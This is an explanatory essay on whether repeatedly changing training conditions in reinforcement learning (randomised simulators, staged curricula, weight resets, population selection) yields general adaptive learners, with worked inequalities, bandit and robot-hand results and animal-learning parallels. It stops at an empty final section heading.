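# Does Repeated Environmental Disruption During Training Select for General Adaptive Learners?

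## Kinds of disruption and kinds of adaptation

Machine-learning systems often train under conditions that keep changing. A simulator may randomly change the friction of a floor every few seconds, or a training schedule may move from easy tasks to hard ones. An algorithm may reset some of a neural network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its response to any input) to random values, or replace the worst networks in a competing population with altered copies of the best. Each is a form of disruption, meaning repeated change during training to the environment, the tasks, the weights or the population of learners. Engineers usually introduce disruption because a system trained under only one set of conditions tends to fail under others, and a simulator never matches the world exactly.

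Beyond the practical hope, researchers often hope that a system that has to cope with constant change will become a good learner in general, able to master new situations quickly. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of one branch of reinforcement learning, gives this as the appeal of methods that train systems to learn: if the environment requires a property such as transferability, training will produce it without careful human design at every step.

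Whether repeated disruption during training selects for general adaptive learners depends on what changes, when it changes, and which of several different abilities the change could reward. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained controllers for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot in a simulator that repeatedly changed the friction of the ground, the robot's load and the strength of its motors. One controller received only the robot's current state and last action, and it settled on a conservative gait for every floor. Another had an extra module that estimated the conditions from the last half second of movement, so its gait changed when the ground did. Both trained on the same ranges of disruption, and the adaptive controller succeeded in 73.5 per cent of simulated test runs, against 62.4 per cent for the other. But disruption alone did not produce this ability to adapt, because engineers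 had designed the module for that purpose and trained it separately.

### In what sense training selects

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function L measures how badly a network with weights θ does on data X. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then takes a small step in the direction that lowers it, θ ← θ − γ∇L(θ; X), where the learning rate γ sets the length of the step. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025), in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, stress that this is slow and can take billions of repetitions, while an animal often needs only a couple of trials.

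Reinforcement learning is used when actions can be scored but the correct actions are not known. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the usual terms. At each moment the robot is in a state, which includes its joint angles, its tilt and whether each foot is touching the ground. It chooses an action, here a target position for each joint, using its policy, a rule that maps states to probabilities of actions. It then receives a reward, a number that rises with forward speed and falls with wasted effort. An episode is one run from a starting state to a fall or a time limit. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward per episode.

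Selection in a population works on many controllers at once. Controllers that score high leave more copies than those that score low, which may leave none, and random changes to the copies produce new variants. If variant i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has relative fitness wᵢ, with the average set to 1, its share changes by qᵢ(wᵢ − 1) in a generation.

Gradient descent normally trains a single network, with no population whose members compete and die, so it is unclear what "selects" means there. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, addresses this with the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology. It gives the change in a population's average trait as Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ), where θ is the trait value and w is fitness. The covariance term measures selection. It moves the average towards trait values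 associated with high fitness, by an amount equal to the population's variance times the slope of fitness on the trait. The other term covers changes in the values themselves. When all members of the population have nearly the same values, the slope becomes a gradient and the equation describes the update of a single set of weights. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates asexual evolution if noise of a particular form is added. Adam, a widely used variant, also needs a change to its momentum term.

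These results support weaker conclusions than they may seem to. Frank presents his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot predict which traits a given run will favour. Ordinary training also does not include Grimmer's noise. It still holds that both processes favour whatever raises the score under the conditions actually met, regardless of what comes later. Training does not favour a controller for being ready for a floor that the simulator has not yet produced, unless that readiness already affects its score. For the same reason, a schedule full of change favours adaptability only where adapting raises the score within the period over which the algorithm adds it up.

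### Two loops

A system that learns to learn changes through two processes. The outer loop is training, which changes weights or selects among systems. The inner loop is adaptation by the trained system with its weights fixed. Meta-learning is outer-loop training that produces an inner-loop learner. Animals offer a rough parallel. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes a process in which the members of a generation learn throughout their lives, everything they have learned disappears when they die, and differences in reproduction slightly shift the balance of traits in the next generation. Pope thinks human evolution is a bad analogy for AI training, but both combine a slow process with a fast one.

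*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how a recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from each moment to the next, can learn without any change in its weights. The outer loop shapes the weights until the network's activity amounts to a learning algorithm, and that algorithm keeps running after the weights are frozen. When a language model or another sequence model learns this way from examples or experience in its input, researchers call it in-context learning.

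The term "adaptation" sometimes also covers changes to the weights. In MAML, a popular method that *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses as its example, the inner loop is gradient descent on the weights. Some current agents based on language models adapt through both context and weights, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) combines the two in a single loop during deployment. The narrower sense, with weights fixed, is still the useful one for judging what a training run has produced, because it separates what the finished system can do from what it could do after further training.

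### What changes, and when

The fastest disruption happens inside an episode. At each time step, Kumar and colleagues' simulator had a 0.4 per cent chance of redrawing its conditions, or about four changes in a full episode of 1,000 steps. Friction ranged from 0.05 to 4.5 and the load from 0 to 6 kilograms. A controller that responds well to a change collects more reward before the episode ends, so the outer loop can favour that response directly.

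Domain randomization, which means training in a simulator with randomly drawn physical or visual parameters, usually changes the parameters between episodes and keeps them fixed while the robot walks. How much the robot can then gain from learning depends on how long the conditions last and whether its memory survives a fall. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) is designed around both factors. Its controller trained on about 100,000 randomly generated robot bodies, kept its memory through repeated attempts with the same body, and was trained to maximize reward over the whole series of attempts. Information from an early fall could therefore increase the reward in a later attempt.

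A slower kind of disruption changes the task distribution, the mix of conditions from which episodes are drawn, over the course of training. Such drift in data or tasks is called non-stationarity. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes a walking robot that trained for 200 million steps on flat ground, then for three successive stages of 50 million steps each, with slopes of up to 10, 15, and 20 degrees respectively. No episode spans two stages, so the robot has to adapt to the change through updates to its weights rather than by responding within an episode. Each stage also included the gentler slopes, so the network kept practicing on flat ground.

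Disruption can also affect the learner instead of its environment. A reset replaces some or all of a network's weights with new random values. Durstewitz and colleagues describe a method by Dohare and colleagues that continuously resets a small percentage of units, chosen because they contribute little to the activity of the rest. In a population, selection replaces whole controllers with altered copies of successful ones.

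Real training runs mix these kinds of disruption. Kumar and colleagues changed the ground within episodes and made the changes in mass, friction and motor strength harder as training went on, so we cannot attribute their robot's abilities to a single kind.

### Five outcomes that look alike

A film of a robot crossing ice without falling does not show whether the robot is adapting to the ice. It may have a robust fixed policy, a way of acting that does not change with what the system has observed about its current environment. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) uses "robust" in this sense, for policies that work across a set of environments. A robot with a fixed policy can still lean into a slope, because tilt is part of the state. But the same state always leads to the same probabilities of action, however long the robot has been on the ice. Sometimes no fixed policy is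 enough. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers collections of systems that no single static linear controller can stabilise, although a controller with a short memory can.

An inner-loop learner acts differently in the same state depending on what has happened earlier. Memory alone is not proof of one, since a robot might use its last few readings only to work out its own speed. The history has to carry information about the environment, such as how slippery the ground is, and that information has to alter behaviour. Even then the learning may be thin. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, separate the general knowledge that a system gathers about a family of tasks from its ability to identify which member of the family it now faces. The robot of Kumar and colleagues mostly does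 the identifying. Its module compresses recent movement into eight numbers, and the walking policy already has a response prepared for them. (Whether an adaptive system is also goal-directed, in that its pursuit of some outcome best explains its behaviour, is a separate matter.)

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new when training resumes and its weights change further. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) describe loss of plasticity as a gradual decline in how well a network adapts to new tasks, until it does significantly worse than a newly initialised one. A plastic network may not adapt to ice at all while its weights are frozen, and a good inner-loop learner may be hard to retrain. One way to measure plasticity is to track how well the network learns each new task as it arrives, but *Can Scale Save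 Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that this works only if the tasks are equally difficult. A robot may learn gravel more slowly than it learned grass because gravel is more difficult, even if the robot has lost no plasticity.

Evolvability is a property of a lineage, and no single controller in the lineage needs to adapt to anything. An evolvable lineage readily produces useful heritable variation when conditions change, such as offspring with a longer stride when the ground turns soft. Constant disturbance does not guarantee evolvability, because it can select instead for robustness to mutation, where mutations do little harm but don't necessarily produce useful variation. Grimmer recounts work on digital organisms by Wilke and colleagues in which high mutation rates favoured this robustness over peak fitness, a result known as "survival of the flattest".

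The remaining possibility is a system that tracks the latest conditions and forgets earlier ones. Durstewitz and colleagues describe this problem, catastrophic forgetting, as the tendency of a model to lose old solutions while it trains on new tasks. A controller that trains on gravel and then on ice may look adaptable until it returns to gravel. It may be plastic, but it lacks stability, the ability to keep performing on tasks it has already met. Animals manage this better in at least one respect. A behaviour that no longer earns a reward can return rapidly once the reward does, which suggests that the animal suppressed the behaviour but kept it. Returning a robot to a floor it trained on earlier tests whether it has also kept what it learned.

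For the walking robot, the disruptions and the outcomes they can favour pair up roughly as follows.

| What changes | On the robot | What may result |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, within an episode | Friction shifts in mid-walk | An inner-loop learner if the controller has usable memory; otherwise a robust fixed policy |
| Environment, between episodes | A new floor or body for each run | The same two, with more to gain from learning if memory outlasts a fall |
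| Task distribution, over training | Steeper slopes arrive in stages | A network that stays plastic, one that loses plasticity, or one that forgets flat ground |
| Weights | Some units restart at random values | Renewed plasticity, possibly at the cost of existing skill |
| Members of a population | Altered copies replace controllers that fall | An evolvable lineage, or one that merely tolerates mutation |

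### What "general" would require

A learner can have each of these abilities and still adapt only to the kinds of change it met in training. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a racing game in which the track varies in slipperiness. Performance on new tracks from the same distribution measures generalization, but only performance on tasks outside that distribution (out-of-distribution performance) bears on whether a learner is general. A robot that adapts to a new friction value between those it trained on has shown generalization, which is easier than adapting to tasks outside the distribution.

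Tests can fall outside the training conditions to different degrees. In simulated tests, Kumar and colleagues raised the maximum friction from 4.5 to 6.0 and the maximum load from 6 to 7 kilograms, which were modest increases in quantities that training had already varied. Liu and colleagues locked a robot's knee while it walked, which left it with three working legs, a body plan absent from their training set. This is a larger change, but perhaps not as large as it looks, because training had already varied joint limits and control gains widely, and a locked knee resembles an extreme case of both. The distance between a test and the training conditions depends on how one describes those conditions, so a claim of generality needs a list of both what training varied and what it left out.

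The test must also measure improvement. A robot that walks equally well throughout a trial on an unfamiliar surface has shown only robustness there. When Liu and colleagues cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place at first and began to walk after seven or eight seconds, which is the kind of improvement to look for. Hoppmann and Scholz define adaptation speed as how quickly performance improves over the learning steps on a new task, and the same measurement applies to tasks outside the training distribution.

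Generality may be hard to achieve. Beck and colleagues warn that meta-learning fits a learning algorithm to its training tasks, which may speed up learning on similar tasks but make the algorithm less general. They consider this risk greatest when the inner loop is a network's memory trained on a narrow range of tasks. An inner loop that performs gradient descent can, under certain conditions, learn any kind of task, but it needs full episodes of experience before it can update. Durstewitz and colleagues likewise hold that the training distribution limits in-context learning. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that walking robots perform worse when loads or friction shift beyond the randomised range. To address this, they adapt a learned model of the robot's dynamics to the conditions it encounters.

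## Working out in advance whether a learner beats a fixed policy

Training favours whatever raises the score, so anyone planning a schedule of disruption can often estimate with a few lines of arithmetic whether a learner would outscore the best fixed policy.

### A robot on two floors

Suppose a robot walks for T steps in each episode. The floor is grass with probability p ≥ 1/2 and otherwise ice, and the robot cannot see which it is on. Each floor needs its own gait. A step earns one point if the gait is right and nothing otherwise.

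A fixed policy that always uses the grass gait earns T points on grass and none on ice, an average of pT. A learner also starts with the grass gait, because grass is likelier, but it switches after one failure. It earns T points on grass and T − 1 on ice. Learning costs c points per episode, perhaps because the robot makes small test movements that slow it down, so the learner averages T − (1 − p) − c. Subtracting pT from this shows that the learner wins when

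(1 − p)(T − 1) > c.

The first factor is the chance that the fixed policy has the wrong gait, and the second is the number of steps left after the learner finds that out. With c = 1 and T = 10, the left side is 4.5 when the floors are equally common, and the learner wins. At p = 0.95 it is 0.45, and the learner loses. When T = 1 the learner never wins, because the episode ends before the robot can use what it discovered.

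If the floor can change mid-episode, T is the number of steps between changes, which averaged 250 in Kumar and colleagues' simulator. Faster change shortens T and leaves less time to benefit from learning. Very slow change does not help either. If the robot trains on grass for months, p is effectively 1 for all that time, and the outer loop can fit the weights to grass. Rarity matters as much as rate, but longer episodes can make up for it. At p = 0.95 and c = 1, the learner beats the fixed policy once episodes last more than 21 steps.

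The example also assumes that a failure is unmistakable. Suppose instead that the signal of success or failure is correct only with probability r, and that the learner decides once, after its first step, which gait to keep. On either floor, it then uses the right gait for the remaining steps with probability r. It beats the fixed policy when (r − p)(T − 1) > c, which requires the signal to be right more often than the grass gait is.

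| Steps T | Share of grass p | Reliability r | (r − p)(T − 1) | Winner when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | Learner |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.45 | Fixed policy |
| 100 | 0.95 | 1 | 4.95 | Learner |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Fixed policy |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.25 | Learner |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.45 | Fixed policy |

A learner with a poor signal can wait for more evidence. In the table's last row, it could keep the grass gait for three steps and then follow the majority of the three signals, which is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Over the remaining seven steps, it would gain (0.896 − 0.75) × 7, or 1.02, just enough to offset the penalty for learning.

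The learner must be compared with the best fixed policy, which may be a compromise. A cautious gait that earned 0.9 points a step on both floors would earn 9 points over ten steps. With equally common floors, perfect feedback and c = 1, the learner would earn 8.5 and the grass gait only 5. Disruption that looks certain to reward learning can therefore reward caution instead, as it did when Kumar and colleagues' non-adaptive controller developed a conservative gait. To estimate how much learning could help in a real simulator, an engineer can train one controller that receives the hidden conditions directly and another that has neither those readings nor a memory. If the two score nearly the same, a learner has little to gain.

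### What fruit flies evolved to learn

The behavioural ecologist David Stephens made a similar argument about animals in 1991. On his theory, learning evolves where the conditions that matter to an animal change between generations but stay fairly stable within its lifetime. No inborn response then stays right for long, but the animal has time to use what it learns. Learning has drawbacks in animals too. A fruit fly that forms long-term memories tends to die sooner and lay fewer eggs, and any learner performs badly at first.

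Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested the theory on fruit flies. They split environmental change into two quantities that correspond closely to p and r: how consistently the same action was best (fixity), and how reliably a fly's experience indicated the best action (reliability). Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, the dissertation that includes this experiment, reports that after 30 generations the interaction of the two determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. The inequality predicts this, since a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth following if each of two actions is best half the time, but not if one action is best 95 per cent of the time.

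A second experiment in the dissertation bears more directly on whether change selects for general learners. Flies evolved for 40 generations in environments where smell, colour, both or neither gave reliable information. Selection improved learning about the reliable cue in particular. Flies became better at learning about smells than about colours where smells were reliable, and the reverse where colours were reliable.

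This is still thin evidence for a general law. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) say that there are few direct tests and that theorists mean very different things by "change". Two models can both predict that change favours learning when one is about change between lifetimes and the other is about change within them.

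Computer simulations allow finer control over the schedule. In *Learning to cope*, González-Mollinedo (2022) simulated populations of 1,000 foragers, each with a small neural network that estimated the quality of food sources. A forager lived for 100 time steps and could not feed while learning, so learning reduced its feeding time. Learning changed four of the network's weights during the forager's life, so it is not an inner loop in the narrow sense, but the trade-off is the same. Learning evolved only in environments unstable enough to make it beneficial and consistent enough for the past to be informative.

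Where learning did evolve, it took one of two forms. "Reckless" learners spent little of their lives learning and adjusted their weights in large steps, and they collected about 49 per cent of the food available to them while feeding. "Fine-tuned" learners took longer, adjusted more carefully, and collected 60 to 80 per cent. The same kind of schedule can therefore produce learners of very different quality. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* adds that learning helps most when changes are frequent or large. The size of a change matters because it determines how much the learner loses by being wrong, which the robot example fixed at one point per step. Frequent change helps the learner when it happens between lifetimes, but too much change within a lifetime would make its experience worthless.

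### Why training on many tasks leads to Bayesian prediction

The inequality can be used to work out which strategy scores higher, but not whether training will find it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows why training can find it when the network has a memory. The paper's simplest case is prediction. A Bayesian predictor begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible explanation of the data it will see. It raises the probability of explanations that fit the data and lowers that of the others, then averages their forecasts, weighted by the updated probabilities.

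In their set-up, each training task has a hidden parameter θ, such as the bias of a coin, drawn with probability P(θ). The network receives the history h of observations so far, but not θ, and assigns a probability π(x|h) to each possible next observation x. Its loss is −log π(x|h) for the observation that follows, so the loss is largest when the network confidently predicted something else.

Many tasks can produce the same history. Across all the training sequences that begin with h, the next observation is x with probability

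P(x|h) = Σ P(θ|h) P(x|θ, h),

where the sum runs over all values of θ. This is exactly the Bayesian forecast. The weights P(θ|h) come from the sampling itself, because tasks that seldom produce h seldom appear among the sequences that begin with it. The network's average loss after h is −Σ P(x|h) log π(x|h), summed over x. That quantity is smallest when π equals P, and any other forecast adds a penalty of Σ P(x|h) log[P(x|h)/π(x|h)], which is always positive. The network therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only by making Bayesian forecasts, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

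If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best forecast for heads after a given number of tosses is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the forecast is 8/12, or about 0.67. This is a little below the observed 0.7 because, among the coins that might have given this result, moderate ones are somewhat more likely than the raw count suggests. A fixed policy would always forecast 0.5.

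How far the flips move the forecast depends on the training distribution. Suppose the coins cluster around fairness as strongly as if the predictor had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. Seven heads in ten flips then move the best forecast only from 0.5 to 57/110, or about 0.52. If every coin is exactly fair, the Bayesian predictor is identical to the fixed policy. Low loss over many tasks is therefore evidence of adaptation only if the tasks differ in ways that can be inferred from the history and that change the best response.

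Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on 1,000 batches of 100 coin sequences, each ten tosses long. They then mapped the network's memory states and found a pattern very similar to the one theory predicts, in which the states track the counts of heads and tails. A head followed by a tail should lead to the same state as a tail followed by a head, because the order of the tosses carries no information about the coin's bias.

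The result depends on several assumptions:

- The memory must be large enough to hold everything in the history that matters to the forecast. For the coins that means two counts, but where the order of events matters, the number of cases to distinguish can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.
- The network must have enough capacity to represent the Bayesian predictor.
- The optimiser must find that predictor, or something close to it. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption".
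- The test tasks must come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the training sample must be large enough to represent it.

Small departures from the last condition are easy to miss. A network trained on sequences of ten tosses makes its final forecast after seeing nine, so even the forecast of 8/12 after ten tosses is one step outside its training. The accuracy of such forecasts depends on how well the network generalizes, which the derivation doesn't cover. Low average loss also doesn't ensure a good forecast after every history, including those from the rare conditions that a designer of disruptions often cares most about. The penalty is an average over histories, weighted by how often each occurs, so a network can be badly wrong after a rare history while its total loss stays close to the minimum.

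*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) takes the same approach to sequences whose statistics change abruptly partway through. A good predictor of these sequences has to identify the current regime and judge whether it has just ended. The argument extends from predictions to actions, and Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) that trained agents closely match the Bayesian optimum on simple tasks. Training an agent to act is harder, however, because the optimal policy is unknown at the start and the agent's choices determine what it observes.

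Meta-learning may also arise without a planned set of tasks. Ortega and colleagues argue that a network with limited memory, trained on one long stream of data, will keep returning to the same internal state. Each stretch between returns then works like a separate task with its own hidden parameter. They add that designers cannot easily control what a system learns to learn in this way. Leaving out deliberate disruption therefore does not rule out an inner-loop learner, since the data may already vary enough to favor one.

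### Near the threshold

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, calculated the best strategy for a simple problem and then checked whether trained networks adopted it. They used a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with uncertain payoffs. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average payoff μ, redrawn for each episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ, and each pull adds noise of standard deviation σₗ. An episode lasts T pulls. The agent tries the uncertain arm n times, then keeps to whichever arm looks better, so its expected total is

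−n + E[(T − n) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0)],

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ. The first term is the average loss from the trial pulls. The second is what the agent can expect to earn afterwards.

This has the same form as the robot example, except that the loss from learning now comes from exploration. If one pull revealed μ exactly, the formula would give a net gain of about 0.083(T − 1) − 1 when σₚ is 1, so exploring would be worthwhile in episodes of 14 pulls or more. When σₚ is 0.5, episodes would need about 237 pulls to break even, because the uncertain arm is better than the safe one in only about 2 per cent of them. A modest cut in the variety of tasks can therefore turn the net gain from learning into a loss.

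With noisy pulls, Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions in which the best strategy explores and conditions in which it never does. Longer episodes enlarged the region where learning is the better strategy. Recurrent networks trained across a grid of values for σₚ and σₗ showed the same two behaviors, and the boundary between them moved with episode length as the theory predicted. Where the best strategy never explores, a network always chose the safe arm, even in episodes where the other arm was better. It had memory and trained on varied tasks, but adapting would have lost more reward than it gained.

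Optimisation became unreliable close to the boundary. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting weights, in settings where learning was slightly better than a fixed policy. Some networks learned to explore, while others never tried the uncertain arm. Both strategies were local maxima, so small changes to the weights could not improve on either. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved alike. One training run near the boundary is therefore weak evidence of what its schedule selects for, and repeating it from several random starts is more informative than running it for longer. Lange and Sprekeler also warn that a strategy trained for one episode length may not suit another. An agent trained on short episodes may have learned to ignore evidence, and may keep ignoring it in longer episodes where it has time to use it.

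### When an agent explores without a reward for exploring

In the robot example, evidence arrives whether or not the learner seeks it. But an agent often has to give up some reward to learn about its surroundings, and designers commonly add a bonus for doing so. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) asked when exploration appears without such a bonus. They proposed three requirements, then removed each in turn: conditions that recur for long enough, a memory that spans episodes, and an objective that credits an action with rewards in later episodes.

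The agent was a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from its recent history. It trained on a three-armed bandit and on gridworlds, which are small maps with holes to avoid and a goal that gave more reward the sooner the agent reached it. After each episode the environment changed with probability 1/n, so conditions lasted n episodes on average. The scores below run from 0 for random action to 1 for an agent that already knows the best action. Each row differs from the baseline in one feature.

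| Training condition | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: n = 30, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| n = 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| n = 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| n = 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.05 | – |
| No credit for later episodes | About the same | 0.41 |

When conditions changed after every episode, the agent did no better than chance in the bandit, as the inequality predicts for T = 1. The agent also needed a minimum amount of memory, which depended on the task. A window of 256 tokens was ample for the bandit but nearly useless in the gridworld, where longer episodes fill the window sooner. If an agent doesn't adapt under a varied schedule, an engineer can check whether the relevant evidence may have left memory before the agent needs it.

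The third requirement turned out to be weaker than Rentschler and Roberts had expected. Without credit for later episodes, the bandit agent still varied its choices at first and varied them less as evidence accumulated. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that it was approximating Thompson sampling, a method that draws a random but plausible value for each option and takes the option with the highest draw. Uncertain options sometimes get high draws, so the agent tries them. They suggest that irrelevant details in the model's context supplied the randomness. They have not established this explanation theoretically.

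Part of the result needs no special mechanism, because even an objective limited to the current episode rewards an agent for using evidence already in its memory. That objective does not reward sacrifices made to obtain evidence. These sacrifices matter more in the gridworld, where the score did fall.

The experiment also gave the agent considerable help. The agent trained on data from randomly chosen actions, and before each test Rentschler and Roberts filled its memory with more random experience. Although the objective did not reward exploration, the agent never had to discover exploration for itself. An agent that gathers its own training data is not given this random experience, and if it settles early on a safe action, it may never collect the evidence that would make learning worthwhile.

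## Randomising the simulator and testing for learning within an episode

Researchers began using domain randomization because policies that work in a simulator often fail on a real robot. A network trained in a single simulator learns behaviour that depends on the simulator's errors, and this behaviour fails on a physical machine. The first remedies concerned vision. Sadeghi and Levine trained quadrotor flight controllers using only synthetic scenes, and Tobin and colleagues trained object detectors using only simple renderings with random lighting, textures and camera positions.

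Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied the idea to physics. They trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Most parameters took new values at the start of each episode and then stayed fixed. They trained the policy to maximise the average reward over these versions of the physics, and gave it a recurrent memory so that it could work out which version it faced. They noted that Antonova and colleagues had earlier trained memoryless policies in the same way, which were robust but had little ability to adapt when the real robot differed from the simulated one.

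Reinforcement learning often trains a second network, the value function, to estimate future reward. Because the value function is needed only during training, Peng and colleagues gave it the true physical parameters from the simulator. They did not give these to the policy, which can learn about the physics only from what happens when it acts. Later projects kept this method.

### Learning in a network's memory

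A year earlier, two groups had shown that recurrent networks can use their memory to learn new tasks after training ends. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) grouped episodes into trials. Within a trial, the task stays the same and the network keeps its memory between episodes. When the trial ends, the task changes and the memory is cleared. Training maximises reward over the whole trial, so a discovery in the first episode can help in later ones.

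On bandit problems, the network came close to the best hand-designed methods. With ten arms and 100 pulls, it earned 83.5 on average, against 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for an approximation to the Gittins index, a Bayes-optimal method for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind, earning 438.9 against 463.7 for the Gittins approximation. The gap closed when Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method. The network's memory was therefore large enough for the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it.

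In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) ran an early test for learning within an episode. They trained a small recurrent network on two-armed bandits whose payoffs changed with every episode, then froze its weights. The frozen network earned more than Thompson sampling but less than the Gittins method. When they removed the network's reward input, performance fell to chance.

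The test is decisive for this bandit because each arm is equally likely to be the better one, so no fixed policy can beat chance. A robot is harder to judge because a fixed policy can often walk or grip well under many conditions.

Comparisons between robot policies with and without memory have given mixed results. In OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a robot hand turned a block to one target orientation after another. Under the same randomization, a policy with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, averaged 18.8 successes in a row, compared with 4.7 for a memoryless policy. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020), randomization helped both types of policy keep a simulated two-legged robot upright under unfamiliar physics, and LSTMs again did best. But in *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with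 Current Feedback* (2023), a memoryless policy performed best in every test on the real robot, ahead of a policy that also received recent observations. The researchers did not try their LSTM on the robot because it might have run too slowly.

We would expect this variation from the inequality for learners and fixed policies, since memory helps little where one good gait suits most conditions. All of these comparisons are between trained networks, so they can show that memory helps but not what the network uses it for.

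Researchers still use this method. *DexHOT* (2026) trains an LSTM policy for a robot hand in 524,288 parallel simulated environments, with random object sizes, masses and friction, random pushes on the object, and delays of up to two control steps.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Someone has to decide how far each parameter should vary. If the ranges are too narrow, the real robot may fall outside them, and if they are too wide at the start, the network may never learn the task. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice for OpenAI's five-fingered hand. They called the method automatic domain randomization, and it works as follows:

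1. Each parameter starts at a single value, which for the hand came from measurements of the real one. Its lower and upper limits are therefore equal.
2. In ordinary training episodes, the simulator draws every parameter uniformly from between its current limits.
3. In the remaining episodes, the algorithm picks one parameter at random, sets it to its lower or upper limit, draws the others as usual and records how well the policy does.
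4. Once it has enough scores for that limit, it averages them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, the limit moves outwards by a fixed step. If the average is at or below a lower threshold, the limit moves inwards.

Each range thus grows only while the policy can cope at its edge. Other curricula choose whole tasks on a similar principle.

Akkaya and colleagues expected this growth to produce inner-loop learning. They reasoned that a network has limited capacity and cannot memorise a separate solution for every environment once there are enough of them, so a network with a memory would have to learn about its environment as it acts. The argument rules out memorising, but the network could still use a single cautious policy for all environments, which needs even less capacity than learning does.

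They measured the breadth of the randomization as the average of log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ) across the parameters, where φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the lower and upper limits of parameter i. In one two-week run, this average rose from −0.881 at an early snapshot to 0.126 at the end, so a typical range became about e^1.007 ≈ 2.7 times as wide.

The main comparison used the block task. A success meant turning the block to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target, and a trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. Every policy had ten trials on the real hand and 500 in a simulator with the manually chosen ranges.

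| Randomization | Training time | Mean successes, simulator | Mean successes, real hand | Median, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 13.78 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Automatic, early snapshot | 0.64 days | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, middle snapshot | 4.37 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Automatic, final snapshot | 13.76 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, largest run | Months, with more computing power | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42.0 |

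At equal training time, the manual policy was slightly better in the simulator and far worse on the real hand. But the manual ranges were out of date, because engineers had tuned them for the 2018 version of the hand and simulator. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 policy again on the modified hand, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. The result is good evidence that automatic ranges save engineers from retuning after every hardware change. It is weaker evidence that they beat careful, current tuning, because manual ranges achieved 18.8 in 2018, more than the 13.3 that automatic ranges achieved here. Akkaya and colleagues also trained only one network for each of the two conditions, so the ten trials show how much results vary between attempts but not how much they vary between training runs.

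Widening the range of randomization gradually mattered, as well as how wide it finally became. Policies trained from scratch at fixed levels of randomization progressed more slowly than those trained with automatic widening, and progress was slowest at the widest level. A schedule of disruption can therefore fail because it starts too hard, even if a policy exists that can handle all of the disruption.

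For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and the network only had to carry them out. The best policy, which trained for months, completed a full scramble of 43 steps in two of ten trials using a cube with sensors inside. When cameras had to supply the positions of the cube's faces too, it did not complete the scramble in any of ten trials.

### Testing the hand for learning

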